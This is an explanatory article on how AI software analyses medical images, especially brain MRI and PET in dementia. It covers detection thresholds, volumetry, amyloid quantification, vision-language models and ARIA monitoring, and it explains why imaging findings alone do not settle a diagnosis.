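# Human Review of AI Findings in Medical Images Before Diagnosis

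## What does AI do with a medical image?

Medical imaging produces pictures of the inside of the body for diagnosis, using X-rays, computed tomography (CT), magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), ultrasound, and scans that follow a radioactive tracer. Radiologists, the doctors who specialise in interpreting these pictures, have had some computer assistance for about thirty years. Since the mid-2010s, software built with artificial intelligence (AI) has taken over a growing part of the work. It outlines tumours, measures regions of the brain, moves urgent scans up the queue and drafts sentences for the report. In a few uses, it issues a result without a human having looked at the image. An AI finding is anything such software reports about an image, from a circle round a suspicious spot to a single number.

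### From the scanner to the diagnosis

For example, the family of a 72-year-old woman notices that she repeats herself. Her neurologist requests a brain MRI and writes on the request that she has had a year of memory loss and may have Alzheimer's disease. A technologist positions her in the scanner, runs the scan and repeats any part that her movement blurred.

AI may help create the image itself. An MRI scanner records radio signals, and software turns them into a picture. GE HealthCare, which makes scanners, sells an AI program called Sonic DL that builds the picture from fewer measurements than a full scan would collect. The company claims this cuts scanning time by up to 86%. A program of this kind does not assess the picture for disease, but everyone who interprets the scan works from the picture it produces.

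The images then go to the hospital's archive, and the scan joins the radiologist's worklist. Software may analyze a copy at this point and return its findings as an extra page or a layer over the images. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review of the field, lists the stages where AI is used: image acquisition, triage, worklist ordering, interpretation and the final report.

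The radiologist opens the scan, reads the neurologist's question, compares the scan with any earlier ones, and goes through the images. The AI findings may be on the screen from the start or appear only at the end, depending on the hospital. The radiologist then writes a report that describes what the images show and ends with a short conclusion. It might say, for example, that the hippocampi, a pair of structures that support memory, are smaller than expected at age 72. The report becomes official when the radiologist signs it.

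The neurologist considers the report alongside the patient's history, memory tests and blood results before diagnosing her, since shrinkage of the hippocampi can have more than one cause. An AI finding in her case therefore goes through two clinicians. The radiologist can check it against the image but may know the patient only from a few lines on a request form, while the neurologist knows the patient but may see only the text of the report. Full human review requires a qualified clinician to check the finding against both the image and the patient's case, with the power to accept, change or reject it before it takes effect.

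### Training, scores and thresholds

Early programs followed rules. Engineers defined the shape, size or texture of the abnormality they wanted to find, and the computer searched for it, according to Brady, Allen and colleagues in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024), a joint statement of five radiology societies.

A deep-learning model, the kind behind most current products, starts without any such description. It is in effect a very long formula with many adjustable numbers, often millions, that turns the brightness of every point in the image into a score between 0 and 1. Developers collect images for which they already have the answer, labelled, say, 1 for a head scan with bleeding and 0 for one without. They run each image through the formula and calculate a penalty based on how far the score is from the label. A common penalty is the negative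 natural logarithm of the score given to the correct answer, so a scan with bleeding incurs a penalty of about 0.11 if it scores 0.9 and about 1.61 if it scores 0.2. An automatic procedure then shifts all the adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and this is repeated many times over the whole collection. Brady and colleagues call this supervised learning, and note that it depends on large sets of images that people have annotated. Afterwards the developers test the model on images they kept out of the training. Because the procedure only lowers the penalty, errors in the labels or gaps in the range of patients can carry over into the finished product.

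The software gives each image a score. An image that scores 0.62 looks more like the positive examples than one that scores 0.35. However, a score of 0.62 does not mean that 62 of every 100 patients with that score have the disease, unless someone has checked the scale against patients' actual outcomes. To turn the score into a yes or a no, someone, usually the manufacturer, must choose a threshold above which the software calls an image positive.

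To see the consequences of this choice, suppose the software scores the scans of 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease.

| Threshold | Disease, called positive | Disease, called negative | No disease, called positive | No disease, called negative | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95 | 5 | 270 | 630 | 95% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 90 | 810 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.7 | 60 | 40 | 18 | 882 | 60% | 98% |

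Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test calls positive. At a threshold of 0.5 that is 80 out of 100. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test calls negative, here 810 out of 900, or 90%. (Neither is the share of positive results that are true, which depends also on how common the disease is among the people tested.)

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 finds 15 more of the people who are ill but raises 180 more false alarms, twelve for each additional case. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 removes 72 false alarms but misses 20 more people who are ill. All three rows use the same model, with only the threshold changed. Which row is best depends on the consequences of missed cases and false alarms, and on who will look at the positives. A hospital that wanted to set normal scans aside without a human reading would need very few misses, while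 one that wanted to interrupt a surgeon at night would worry more about false alarms.

Researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area is a single figure that does not depend on the choice of threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen image with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1.0 is perfect ranking. The area is useful for comparing models, but it does not measure how well a model performs at the one threshold used for a patient.

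Human readers also use thresholds. Radiologists use a five-step scale to grade suspicion of cancer on prostate MRI. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a study in which 61 readers assessed 360 prostate MRI examinations. Without AI, their area under the curve was 0.882. When the researchers counted grade 3 and above as positive, the readers' sensitivity was 94.3% and their specificity was 46.7%, so they caught nearly all the clinically significant cancers but also classed more than half of the examinations without one as positive.

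A single accuracy figure deserves some suspicion. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford University, described to Knowable Magazine a hypothetical tool that detects 95% of the nodules on chest CT scans, where radiologists detect 90%. He used the example to illustrate that radiologists would find some of the nodules the tool missed. But both figures are sensitivities, and without the matching specificities nobody could tell whether the tool was better at reading scans or merely had a lower threshold for flagging nodules.

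### What the software puts out

Detection software marks places on the image. It is the oldest type of AI in radiology. According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), the first radiology product on the list kept by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale, was ImageChecker in 1998. It marked suspicious areas on mammograms. A mark is easy to check in one respect, because the radiologist knows where to look, but finding anything the software missed means searching the whole image.

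Other programs attach a score or category to a lesion or to the whole examination, such as the probability that a lump is cancer. Some scores are forecasts. Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Roundup of FDA News* (2026) listed brain MRI software that may help predict whether mild cognitive impairment, a measurable decline in memory or thinking that leaves daily life largely intact, will progress to Alzheimer's disease. A forecast is harder to review than a mark because no spot on the image shows whether the forecast is right. The radiologist can still judge whether the scan was good enough and whether the patient resembles those in the training data.

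Urgency flags change the order in which radiologists read images, but leave the reading to them. Software scans incoming studies for bleeding in the brain, a collapsed lung or a clot in the arteries of the lung, and moves suspected cases to the top of the worklist. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* cites a clinical deployment in which the mean time to a report on CT scans that did show a lung clot fell from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes. In a simulation with chest X-rays, the average time for collapsed lungs fell further, from 80.1 to 35.6 minutes, though the longest waits could grow without safeguards. This is probably because patients whose collapsed lungs the software misses wait while others go ahead, so flagging can do harm even when a radiologist eventually reads every scan.

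Measurement software quantifies features of an image. Icobrain, made by the GE HealthCare company icometrix, measures brain structures and lesions on MRI. RTTNews' *GE HealthCare's Icometrix Seeks FDA Clearance For New AI Brain MRI Tools* (2026) describes a planned addition that would outline brain tumours, calculate their volume and track it before and after treatment. A radiologist can see when the outline includes healthy tissue, but recalculating the volume by hand would remove much of the reason for using the software.

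Other programs draft the report. They use models trained on both images and text, and their drafts for chest X-rays have satisfied expert raters under restricted conditions. A draft contains many AI findings, including statements that something is absent, and each needs its own check. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) states that no device on the FDA's list uses generative AI, which composes new text or images. If that is right, the list included no report-drafting programs as of September 2026.

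The last use is autonomous reading, in which the software issues a result without a human having read the image. IntuitionLabs names LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, as the first autonomous AI diagnostic system. It examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes.

Several of these products may use much the same model. Given a score of 0.8 for bleeding in the brain, a product can outline the suspected bleed on the scan, move the patient up the reading list, add a sentence to a draft report, or send out the finding as a result. These uses differ in who acts on the finding next and whether that person has seen the image.

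### How much of it there is

The FDA publishes the most widely used count of AI-enabled medical devices. Its list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, identifies those that companies may sell in the United States. In early 2026 it held about 1,400 devices, roughly three-quarters of them for radiology. The update of 4 September 2026, which covers decisions up to 29 June, brought the total to 1,614. Mesko counts 1,230 of those, or 76%, under radiology.

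Radiology's share of authorisations has changed less than the total. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, analysed the 1,430 authorisations dated up to the end of 2025. Radiology's share peaked at 85.5% in 2020–2022 and fell to 77.5% in 2023–2025. Radiology authorisations still rose from 347 to 614 between those two periods, but other specialties grew faster from a small base.

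Lee and Youn count authorisations, so an updated product appears as a new entry if the FDA authorised it separately. The FDA compiles its list largely by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, and cautions that the list is not comprehensive. Some of the listed devices do not interpret images. The consultancy Innolitics counted 86 newly authorised devices in the second quarter of 2026, of which 23 were equipment with built-in AI, such as scanners and sensors, rather than standalone software. Carey reported in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* that the most common type among the 211 devices the FDA added in July 2025 was software for processing and managing radiological images, with 58 clearances.

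Lee and Youn point out that authorisation does not mean a device has been adopted. Nor does it prove that the device benefits patients. Of the devices they studied, 96% reached the market because the maker showed that they were substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials behind the 1,357 devices cleared by early December 2025. He could link 34 to a registered prospective trial, and found three devices that researchers had evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or return to hospital.

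### Where the human comes in

A human could check an AI finding before a flag reorders the worklist, while the radiologist reads the scan, when the radiologist signs the report, or when the neurologist considers it. The check could be a glance at the marked spot, a complete reading of the image, including the unmarked parts, or just a look through a draft to see whether it makes sense. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* holds that final supervision by a radiologist must remain part of all AI-supported work, but LumineticsCore already runs without a human reader.

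Regulators have not settled this question. In August 2026, the FDA proposed a framework for comment that would assess each generative AI device by its degree of autonomy and the harm a wrong output could cause, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). For the woman with memory loss, the practical questions are at what point a person must check the software's findings before they become part of her diagnosis, and what that person must do for it to count as checking.

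## What can AI detect of neurodegenerative disease in a brain scan?

The 72-year-old woman's MRI showed hippocampi smaller than expected for her age. In neurodegenerative diseases, nerve cells gradually stop working and die, and lost tissue is one of several signs these diseases leave on a scan. MRI shows where the brain has shrunk. Positron emission tomography (PET), which follows a radioactive tracer through the body, can show deposits of the protein amyloid or how much glucose each part of the brain is using. AI software turns these signs into numbers or categories, and the evidence for it is much stronger for some uses than for others.

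### The size of brain regions

Radiologists usually judge shrinkage by eye, whereas volumetry software measures it. The software first divides the MRI into regions, a step called segmentation, in which a model assigns every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) to the hippocampus, another structure or the fluid around the brain. It then counts the voxels in a region to calculate the region's volume. If 5,600 voxels of one cubic millimetre each are labelled as hippocampus, the two hippocampi have a combined volume of 5.6 millilitres. The software adjusts for head size, because people with larger skulls tend to have larger brains, and compares the result with a reference population of healthy people of the same age and sex.

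Suppose healthy 72-year-old women have an average hippocampal volume of 7.0 millilitres, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The patient's volume of 5.6 millilitres is 1.4 millilitres below average, or 1.75 standard deviations. If volumes follow a bell curve, about 4% of healthy women her age have hippocampi this small or smaller, so the software puts her at the 4th percentile.

A low percentile means that a measurement is unusual among healthy people, which is some way from meaning that the person is ill. A hospital that flags everything below the 5th percentile will flag 5% of healthy people for each region it measures. With 20 regions that varied independently, 64% of healthy people would have at least one flag. (Real regions tend to vary together, so the true share is lower, but it is still well above 5%.)

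Small errors in the outline can also change the result. If the patient moved and the software drew her hippocampi 5% too large, their measured volume would be 5.88 millilitres, at the 8th percentile, and the flag would disappear. A radiologist who sees only the percentile cannot notice this error.

Mirkin and Albensi's review of the field, *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging in the diagnosis* (2023), lists the regions that typically shrink in Alzheimer's disease: the hippocampus, amygdala, entorhinal cortex and parahippocampal gyrus, all in the inner part of the temporal lobe. The review adds that the hippocampus also shrinks in Parkinson's disease, depression and several other conditions, and that it does not shrink in one atypical form of Alzheimer's.

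Even a perfectly accurate volume measurement may not improve a radiologist's diagnosis. To find out whether it does, researchers need a reader study, which has radiologists interpret the same scans with and without the software and compares both sets of answers with a reference diagnosis.

### Why known patients are easier to sort

Some researchers train programs to diagnose disease directly from brain volumes, without a radiologist. News coverage in 2026 put the accuracy of one such program, from Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts, at about 93%. According to the Romanian news agency Mediafax, it used 95 of the brain's nearly 200 regions, on 815 scans of people aged 69 to 84: 281 of people with normal mental function, 332 of people with mild cognitive impairment and 202 of people with confirmed Alzheimer's disease. Volume loss in the hippocampus, amygdala and entorhinal cortex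 was the main predictor. Women showed loss in the left middle temporal cortex and men in the right entorhinal cortex, a difference the researchers think may reflect hormonal changes.

An accuracy of 93% is far better than guessing, but it is a stronger result for sorting all three groups than for separating only the healthy and Alzheimer's groups, which is much easier. A program that always answered "mild impairment" would be right on 41% of the 815 scans. On the healthy and Alzheimer's groups alone, a program that always answered "normal" would be right 58% of the time.

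Neither case matches the task in a memory clinic, where neurologists most want help with people whose symptoms are early or uncertain. In the earlier hypothetical example, hippocampal volume averages 7.0 millilitres in healthy people and 5.0 in people with established Alzheimer's disease, with a standard deviation of 0.8 in both groups. A cut-off at 6.0 classifies 89% of each group correctly. If the patients are instead at an earlier stage and average 6.2, the best cut-off is 6.6, and it classifies only 69% of each group correctly. A hospital that kept the old cut-off of 6.0 would detect just 40% of the early patients. The measurement is as precise as before, but the two groups are harder to tell apart because their volumes overlap more.

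Clinicians also see patients who belong to none of the three groups. Somebody with depression or Parkinson's disease may have a small hippocampus, and a program whose only categories are "normal", "mild impairment" and "Alzheimer's" has to put that person in one of them. In a research collection, the program has to reproduce a diagnosis that clinicians have already made, but in the clinic there is no diagnosis yet.

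### Amyloid on PET

Amyloid PET is a scan for amyloid, one of the proteins that define Alzheimer's disease. A technologist injects a radioactive tracer that binds to amyloid, and the scanner records where it collects. Mirkin and Albensi list three FDA-approved amyloid tracers: florbetaben, florbetapir and flutemetamol. Readers traditionally judge each scan positive or negative by eye.

The software measures amyloid by comparing standardised uptake values, each of which is the concentration of radioactivity in tissue divided by the injected dose per kilogram of body weight. It divides the value for the parts of the cortex where amyloid usually gathers by the value for a reference region that normally has little of it, commonly the cerebellum at the back of the brain. The result is called the uptake ratio. Dose and body weight cancel out, so a heavier patient or a slightly smaller injection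 should not change the ratio.

However, the tracers bind differently, and a ratio of 1.3 with one may correspond to a lower ratio with another. The Centiloid scale puts them on common ground. Zero is the average of young healthy adults and 100 is the average of people with typical Alzheimer's dementia:

Centiloids = 100 × (patient's ratio − young healthy average) ÷ (Alzheimer's average − young healthy average)

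Suppose the two averages are 1.0 and 2.0 with one tracer. A patient with a ratio of 1.3 then has 30 Centiloids. With another tracer, the averages might be 1.0 and 1.6, and a ratio of 1.18 would give the same 30. To work out the conversion for a new tracer, researchers scan the same people with it and with the tracer that originally defined the scale. Results below 0 or above 100 are possible because both ends of the scale are averages.

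Most of this is arithmetic, but the software has to locate the regions correctly. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) describes NeuroQuant PET, which the FDA cleared that summer, as atlas-based, meaning it fits a standard map of the brain to the patient's scan and measures the uptake in each region. In a badly shrunken brain, the map may include fluid where there used to be cortex, which lowers the average uptake. A reviewer can check for this on the image but cannot infer it from the Centiloid figure.

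The evidence that Centiloid measurement improves on visual reading is weaker than the scale's precision suggests. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reported on a large study of amyloid scans from many US facilities, including small community centres, which found visual reading effective and Centiloid measurement feasible on ordinary scans. Feasibility does not show how many visual readings the measurement would correct. In Europe, Centiloid measurement is approved as an optional addition to visual reading. Mirkin and Albensi also cite research in which uptake ratios overestimated amyloid in people with normal cognition, an error that could make a negative scan appear borderline.

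### Telling one dementia from another

Another tracer, fluorodeoxyglucose (FDG), behaves much like glucose, the brain's main fuel. Areas where nerve cells are failing take up less of it. In Alzheimer's disease, uptake typically falls first in the posterior cingulate cortex and the precuneus, near the midline towards the back of the brain, and in the parietal and temporal lobes at the sides. It falls later in the frontal lobes. Other dementias have their own patterns. Few doctors see enough of these scans to know every pattern well, so the task suits a pattern classifier, a program that scores a scan against each of several diagnoses and reports the best match.

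Colleagues kept asking David Jones, a neurologist at the Mayo Clinic in the United States, to interpret FDG-PET scans, so his team built a classifier called StateViewer to share that expertise more widely. *How AI Could Help Doctors Diagnose the Right Dementia* (Spichak, 2026) describes the team's study, published in *Neurology* in 2025, which used scans of more than 3,600 older adults who were healthy or had one of nine dementias. The scans were taken within two and a half years of diagnosis. StateViewer picked the right category with 88% accuracy. That is lower than Worcester's figure, but the task was harder because the program had to choose among diseases that doctors confuse with one another. The accuracy figure measures agreement with the diagnoses in the patients' records, some of which may have been wrong.

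The study also found that radiologists who had StateViewer's output were over three times more likely to make the correct diagnosis. Their accuracy could not have tripled if they were already right more than a third of the time, so the figure is most probably an odds ratio. If so, readers who were right on 50% of scans without help would be right on about 75% with it, and readers who began at 60% would reach about 82%. Jones told Spichak that the Mayo Clinic now uses StateViewer to help distinguish 14 causes of dementia, including normal pressure hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid that doctors can treat.

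Spichak also describes a study of dementia with Lewy bodies, a disease related to Parkinson's that doctors often mistake for Alzheimer's. David Vaillancourt's group at the University of Florida used free-water imaging, an MRI method that tracks how fluid moves in brain tissue. The FDA has authorised an AI program that uses this method to help diagnose Parkinson's disease. The researchers trained an algorithm on 310 scans of people with Alzheimer's disease, people with Lewy body dementia and healthy people, then tested it on just over 70 new scans. It distinguished the two dementias 99% of the time and separated people with dementia from healthy people more than 90% of the time. Post-mortem examination, which is a stronger check than a clinical diagnosis, confirmed the predictions in 13 participants.

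With about 70 test scans, one mistake changes the accuracy by more than a percentage point. The selection of patients is a bigger concern. Everyone with Lewy body dementia in the study had tested negative for amyloid, but many patients have a mixture of proteins in the brain. The researchers therefore distinguished the two diseases in the patients where they overlap least, and plan to include amyloid-positive patients next.

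### Models for the whole examination

Each of these programs does one narrow task chosen beforehand. At the University of Michigan, a group led by the neurosurgeon Todd Hollon has built a broader model called Prima, which reads a complete brain MRI and suggests diagnoses from more than 50 possibilities. It is a vision-language model, trained on both images and text like the report-drafting programs. According to Technology Networks' *This AI Model Can Diagnose a Brain MRI in Seconds*, a republished press release, the team trained it on every MRI the university's health system had stored since it went digital, over 200,000 studies containing 5.6 million sequences (the series of images that make up an examination). They tested it on more than 30,000 studies over a year. Prima outperformed other AI models and ranked cases by urgency.

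A year of unselected hospital scans is a much better test than a curated research collection. The reported "up to 97.5% accuracy" is less informative. Technology Networks does not define the figure, but "up to" suggests it is the best result rather than the average across the roughly 50 diagnoses. Accuracy is also not a helpful measure for rare conditions. If 2.5% of patients have a certain disease, a program that never reports it is 97.5% accurate for that disease. The release gives no separate result for dementia and no comparison with radiologists, and it describes the research as in an initial stage of evaluation.

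Prima also receives the patient's history and the doctor's reason for ordering the scan. Radiologists use the same information, and it should help. But if the request reads "a year of memory loss, possible Alzheimer's disease" and the model returns "Alzheimer's disease", its answer may be based partly on the request. The neurologist could then mistake a repetition of her own suspicion for independent confirmation.

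Hollon's group tested for this in a later model, Neuro-VL, which they trained on nearly one million MRI and CT studies from about 450,000 Michigan patients (Zhao, Rao and colleagues, 2026, *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*). They asked for interpretations of 320 studies that radiologists had reported as normal, using either a neutral question or a loaded one that assumed an abnormality. Neuro-VL avoided inventing a significant abnormality in 96.1% of answers to the neutral question and 95.6% of answers to the loaded one. The rate for OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.4 fell from 87.7% to 64.1%, and to 51.4% when the loaded question also named a location.

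The next test used 246 MRI studies showing either a glioma, a type of brain tumour, or an infarct, an area of tissue that has died for lack of blood. GPT-5.4's interpretation was correct 99.6% of the time when the prompt contained the correct diagnosis, but only 44.5% of the time when it contained a wrong one. Neuro-VL's accuracy fell from 95.1% to 90.2%. A model can therefore look almost perfect when the referring doctor already had the right idea and fail when the doctor did not, which is when a second opinion is worth having. Gliomas and infarcts are distinct lesions, and it is not known whether a misleading request would affect Neuro-VL as little when the only sign is slight shrinkage.

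Neuro-VL beat GPT-5.4 by an average of 15.9 percentage points on 31,975 multiple-choice and similar questions about finding, describing and diagnosing abnormalities. But much of what it learned, and many of the reference answers, came from radiologists' reports. If radiologists at Michigan tended not to mention mild shrinkage of the hippocampus, the model would have been unlikely to learn to mention it, and the test would not have penalised it for leaving it out. Zhao and colleagues also compared Neuro-VL only with other AI models, not with radiologists, and used another language model to judge its written reports. Their results show that Neuro-VL did better than the other models on these tests, but they don't establish that a radiologist would diagnose dementia more accurately with it.

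### Watching for side effects of treatment

AI can also be used after diagnosis, to check scans for side effects of treatment. The antibody drugs lecanemab and donanemab remove amyloid and slow cognitive decline in early Alzheimer's disease, but they can cause swelling or bleeding in the brain, known as amyloid-related imaging abnormalities (ARIA). ARIA-E is swelling, or fluid in the grooves of the brain's surface. ARIA-H is bleeding, either as tiny spots (microhaemorrhages) or as a film of old blood on the surface (superficial siderosis). The review *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Imaging Dementia* notes that most cases cause no symptoms but that a few have been fatal. Patients therefore have repeated MRI scans, which help doctors decide whether to continue, pause or stop the drug.

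Software is better suited to finding changes after treatment begins than to diagnosis, because it can compare new scans with one taken before treatment. According to the review *From Lesion to Decision*, icobrain aria, the best-studied product, aligns the old and new scans, outlines abnormalities, excludes those already present, and displays the rest over the image with counts and volumes. The counts directly inform treatment. Under the usual grading, up to four new microhaemorrhages are mild, five to nine are moderate, and ten or more are severe. The FDA cleared the program in November 2024 as software that assists detection and diagnosis.

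Human readers miss some cases of ARIA. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Imaging Dementia* cites an analysis of drug trials in which local radiologists missed 31% of ARIA-E events, and Diagnostic Imaging reports miss rates of 14% to 42% for ARIA in earlier research.

The main reader study, *Artificial Intelligence Assistive Software Tool for Automated Detection and Quantification* (2024), used scans of 199 patients from trials of aducanumab, an earlier drug of the same type. Sixteen US radiologists, two of them neuroradiologists, read each pair of scans with and without icobrain aria.

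| Finding | Area under the curve, without AI | Area under the curve, with AI | Sensitivity, without AI | Sensitivity, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA-E (swelling or fluid) | 0.82 | 0.87 | 71% | 87% |
| ARIA-H (bleeding) | 0.78 | 0.83 | 69% | 79% |

Out of every 100 patients with ARIA-E, the radiologists missed 29 on their own and 13 with the software. Specificity stayed above 80% for both types of ARIA. Even with the software, the radiologists missed about four in ten cases of superficial siderosis. Their sensitivity was 59.9%, up from 49.7% without it, according to Innolitics' summary of the data behind the clearance.

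This is far better evidence than exists for most of the other uses, but it comes from past cases in drug trials, and 84 of the 199 patients had both kinds of ARIA. *Assessing the impact of automated assistive automated detection and severity grading software* (Liseune, Magalhães and colleagues, 2025) describes what is apparently the same study, in which 16 radiologists read 199 aducanumab cases. It notes that none of them was an expert in ARIA. Three expert neuroradiologists provided the reference answers. Readers with more experience of ARIA would probably have gained less from the software. Liseune, Magalhães and their colleagues all work for icometrix, which makes the software.

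The software's performance on its own shows why a radiologist needs to check its findings. Innolitics' *icobrain aria* lists a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 66%, apparently for ARIA-H, since the figures go with the type of MRI that shows blood. At that specificity, the software marks bleeding in 34 of every 100 patients who have none. The assisted radiologists raised far fewer false alarms, with a specificity above 80%, but their sensitivity of 79% suggests they also dismissed some bleeds the software had found.

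In September 2026, a panel of neuroradiologists and Alzheimer's clinicians writing in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* gave such software conditional support. Imaging Technology News' *AI May Help Detect ARIA on MRI During Alzheimer's Therapy* (2026) reports that the panel wants it used strictly in a "radiologist-in-the-loop" framework, to supplement expert interpretation and not replace it. The panel supports the software partly because of the expected workload. If 10% of US patients with mild cognitive impairment or early Alzheimer's dementia took these drugs, monitoring could require another 7 to 8 million MRI examinations.

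*AI 輔助阿茲海默症 MRI 異常偵測 提升患者治療安全性* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the panel's statement, reports that the panel weighed a gain in sensitivity of about 16 percentage points for ARIA-E and 10 for ARIA-H against a fall in specificity of 3% to 9%. The gains are identical to those in the 2024 reader study, so the panel may have relied heavily on it. If 100 of 1,000 monitoring scans showed ARIA-E, the software would help radiologists find 16 more cases but would also produce 27 to 81 more false alarms. The panel considered this trade-off worthwhile because a missed case can mean another dose of a drug that is harming the patient. A false alarm is also harmful if it leads the doctor to interrupt a treatment that was working.

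Under the panel's conditions, as 何 reports them, the radiologist remains responsible for the final diagnosis and must check the software's output against the complete MRI and the patient's history. Hospitals should standardise how they scan, train their radiologists, test the software on their own scans, audit quality continuously and contribute to registries that follow treated patients. The panel notes that the commercial products differ in FDA clearance, capabilities and supporting evidence, so a hospital cannot assume that icobrain aria's results apply to a competing product. Testing outside drug trials has begun on a small scale. *Artificial Intelligence Monitoring of ARIA‐H in Real‐World Patients Receiving Anti‐Amyloid Therapy* (Xie, Brown and colleagues, 2025) assessed a different program, from Siemens Healthineers, on scans of 49 patients treated at the University of Pennsylvania.

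## Why does a sign of disease in a scan not settle the diagnosis?

The neurologist now knows that the 72-year-old woman's hippocampi are small, but not why. Suppose she orders an amyloid PET scan, the software puts the result at 45 Centiloids, and the radiologist agrees that the scan is positive. Writing "Alzheimer's disease" in the woman's notes would make three claims: that the scans show shrinkage and amyloid, that she has the disease process called Alzheimer's, and that this process is causing her memory loss. The radiologist can check the first claim on the images, but the other two depend on evidence from elsewhere, even if the software measured everything correctly.

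### From the image to the symptoms

Other conditions also shrink the hippocampi, so small hippocampi are weak evidence of Alzheimer's. *Revised criteria for the diagnosis and staging of Alzheimer's disease* (Jack, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) uses two proteins as evidence of the disease process itself: amyloid, which forms plaques between nerve cells, and tau, which forms tangles inside them. Amyloid PET is one accepted test. Doctors can also measure the proteins in spinal fluid or in blood, where a leading marker is a form of tau called p-tau217. Under the criteria, a blood test must be at least 90% accurate against an established reference test.

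Amyloid PET can miss sparse plaques but reliably detects moderate or frequent ones. Over 90% of people with that many plaques at autopsy also have enough tangles for a pathologist to diagnose Alzheimer's. A positive amyloid scan is therefore good evidence of the disease process, and much better than small hippocampi.

To connect that process to the woman's symptoms, the neurologist needs to know when the forgetting began, how fast it has worsened and whether it interferes with daily life. Her family may describe this better than she can. Cognitive tests show which abilities are failing. In typical Alzheimer's disease, the brain does not store new information properly, so a hint does little to help the person recall it, whereas people with depression often remember when prompted. Blood tests can reveal an underactive thyroid or a lack of vitamin B12, and one of her medicines may be impairing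 her memory.

Other brain diseases are harder to rule out. Jack and colleagues name the three most common: disease of the brain's blood vessels, build-up of alpha-synuclein (the protein involved in Parkinson's disease and Lewy body dementia), and a disease of old age involving the protein TDP-43. In *Alzheimer Disease as a Clinical-Biological Construct*, Dubois, Villain and colleagues (2024) say that Alzheimer's occurs together with these diseases more often than not. Finding one of them does not settle the cause either. *Epidemiological Pathology of Dementia*, a British autopsy study, found blood-vessel damage in 84% of people who had had dementia and 71% of those who had not.

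Symptoms alone can lead to a wrong diagnosis. Some early trials of amyloid-removing drugs enrolled people whom doctors had diagnosed with Alzheimer's from their symptoms, without an amyloid test. Jack and colleagues report that 30% of them had normal amyloid scans, so they did not have the disease the drugs were meant to treat.

### Amyloid in people with normal cognition

Finding amyloid in someone with memory loss does not settle the cause, because healthy people often have it too. *Prevalence of Cerebral Amyloid Pathology in Persons Without Dementia* (Jansen, Ossenkoppele and Knol, 2015) pooled 55 studies that tested 7,583 people for amyloid using PET scans or spinal fluid. From age 50 to age 90, the share with amyloid rose from 10% to 44% among people with normal cognition and from 27% to 71% among people with mild cognitive impairment. Among people who scored normally on tests, those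 who had sought medical help for their memory had amyloid about as often as those who had not.

Most of the healthy volunteers had answered advertisements, and the studies usually excluded people with other serious illnesses, so the percentages may differ for patients at a general hospital. However, *Prevalence of preclinical Alzheimer disease*, which used a representative sample of 70-year-olds, found signs of amyloid in the spinal fluid of 22.8% of those with normal cognition.

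The choice of test also makes a large difference to how many people show signs of disease. In *Prevalence of high-risk plasma p-tau217 levels and 5-year transition of risk status*, Dittrich, Arslan and colleagues (2026) found high-risk levels of p-tau217 in the blood of only 3.6% of 70-year-olds in Gothenburg, Sweden. The figure is probably this low because amyloid can show up in spinal fluid well before p-tau217 in the blood reaches a level researchers call high-risk.

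The largest recent study, *Prevalence of Alzheimer's disease pathology in the community* (Aarsland, Sunde and colleagues, 2025), used the same blood marker to test samples from 11,486 Norwegians aged over 57. It estimated that fewer than 8% of people aged 58 to 69 had the brain changes of Alzheimer's, compared with 65.2% of those over 90. These figures include people with dementia, so they are not directly comparable with the figures for healthy volunteers. Among people aged 70 or over, 10% had the changes but no cognitive impairment, 10.4% had the changes and mild impairment, and 9.8% had the changes and dementia. About a third of the people in this age group with signs of the disease therefore had no symptoms of it. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre noted that Norway's population is fairly homogeneous, so the shares may be different elsewhere.

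Amyloid can therefore appear on the scan of someone whose memory loss has another cause. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients aged about 70 with memory loss, 40 have Alzheimer's, all with amyloid, and 60 have memory loss from another cause. If those 60 have amyloid as often as healthy 70-year-olds do (22.8%), about 14 of them will also have a positive scan. Of the 54 positive scans, 14, or 26%, would correctly show amyloid that was not the cause of the memory loss. With the 44% rate from Jansen and colleagues for age 90, the share would be 39%. Better software would not lower these percentages, because the scans already detect amyloid correctly.

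### Two definitions of Alzheimer's disease

Experts disagree about whether a healthy person with amyloid has Alzheimer's disease. *Changing definitions of disease*, a history of the question, counts nine revisions of the diagnostic criteria by three groups since 2007. In 2024, Jack and colleagues, writing for a workgroup convened by the Alzheimer's Association, a US charity, defined the disease biologically. Under this definition, an abnormal amyloid scan is sufficient for the diagnosis, with or without symptoms. Dubois and colleagues, writing the same year for the International Working Group, a panel of dementia specialists, required both positive tests for the disease's proteins and cognitive deficits in a recognised pattern.

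| Patient | Alzheimer's Association workgroup | International Working Group |
|---|---|---|
| Memory loss, small hippocampi, no test for amyloid or tau | No diagnosis yet | No diagnosis yet |
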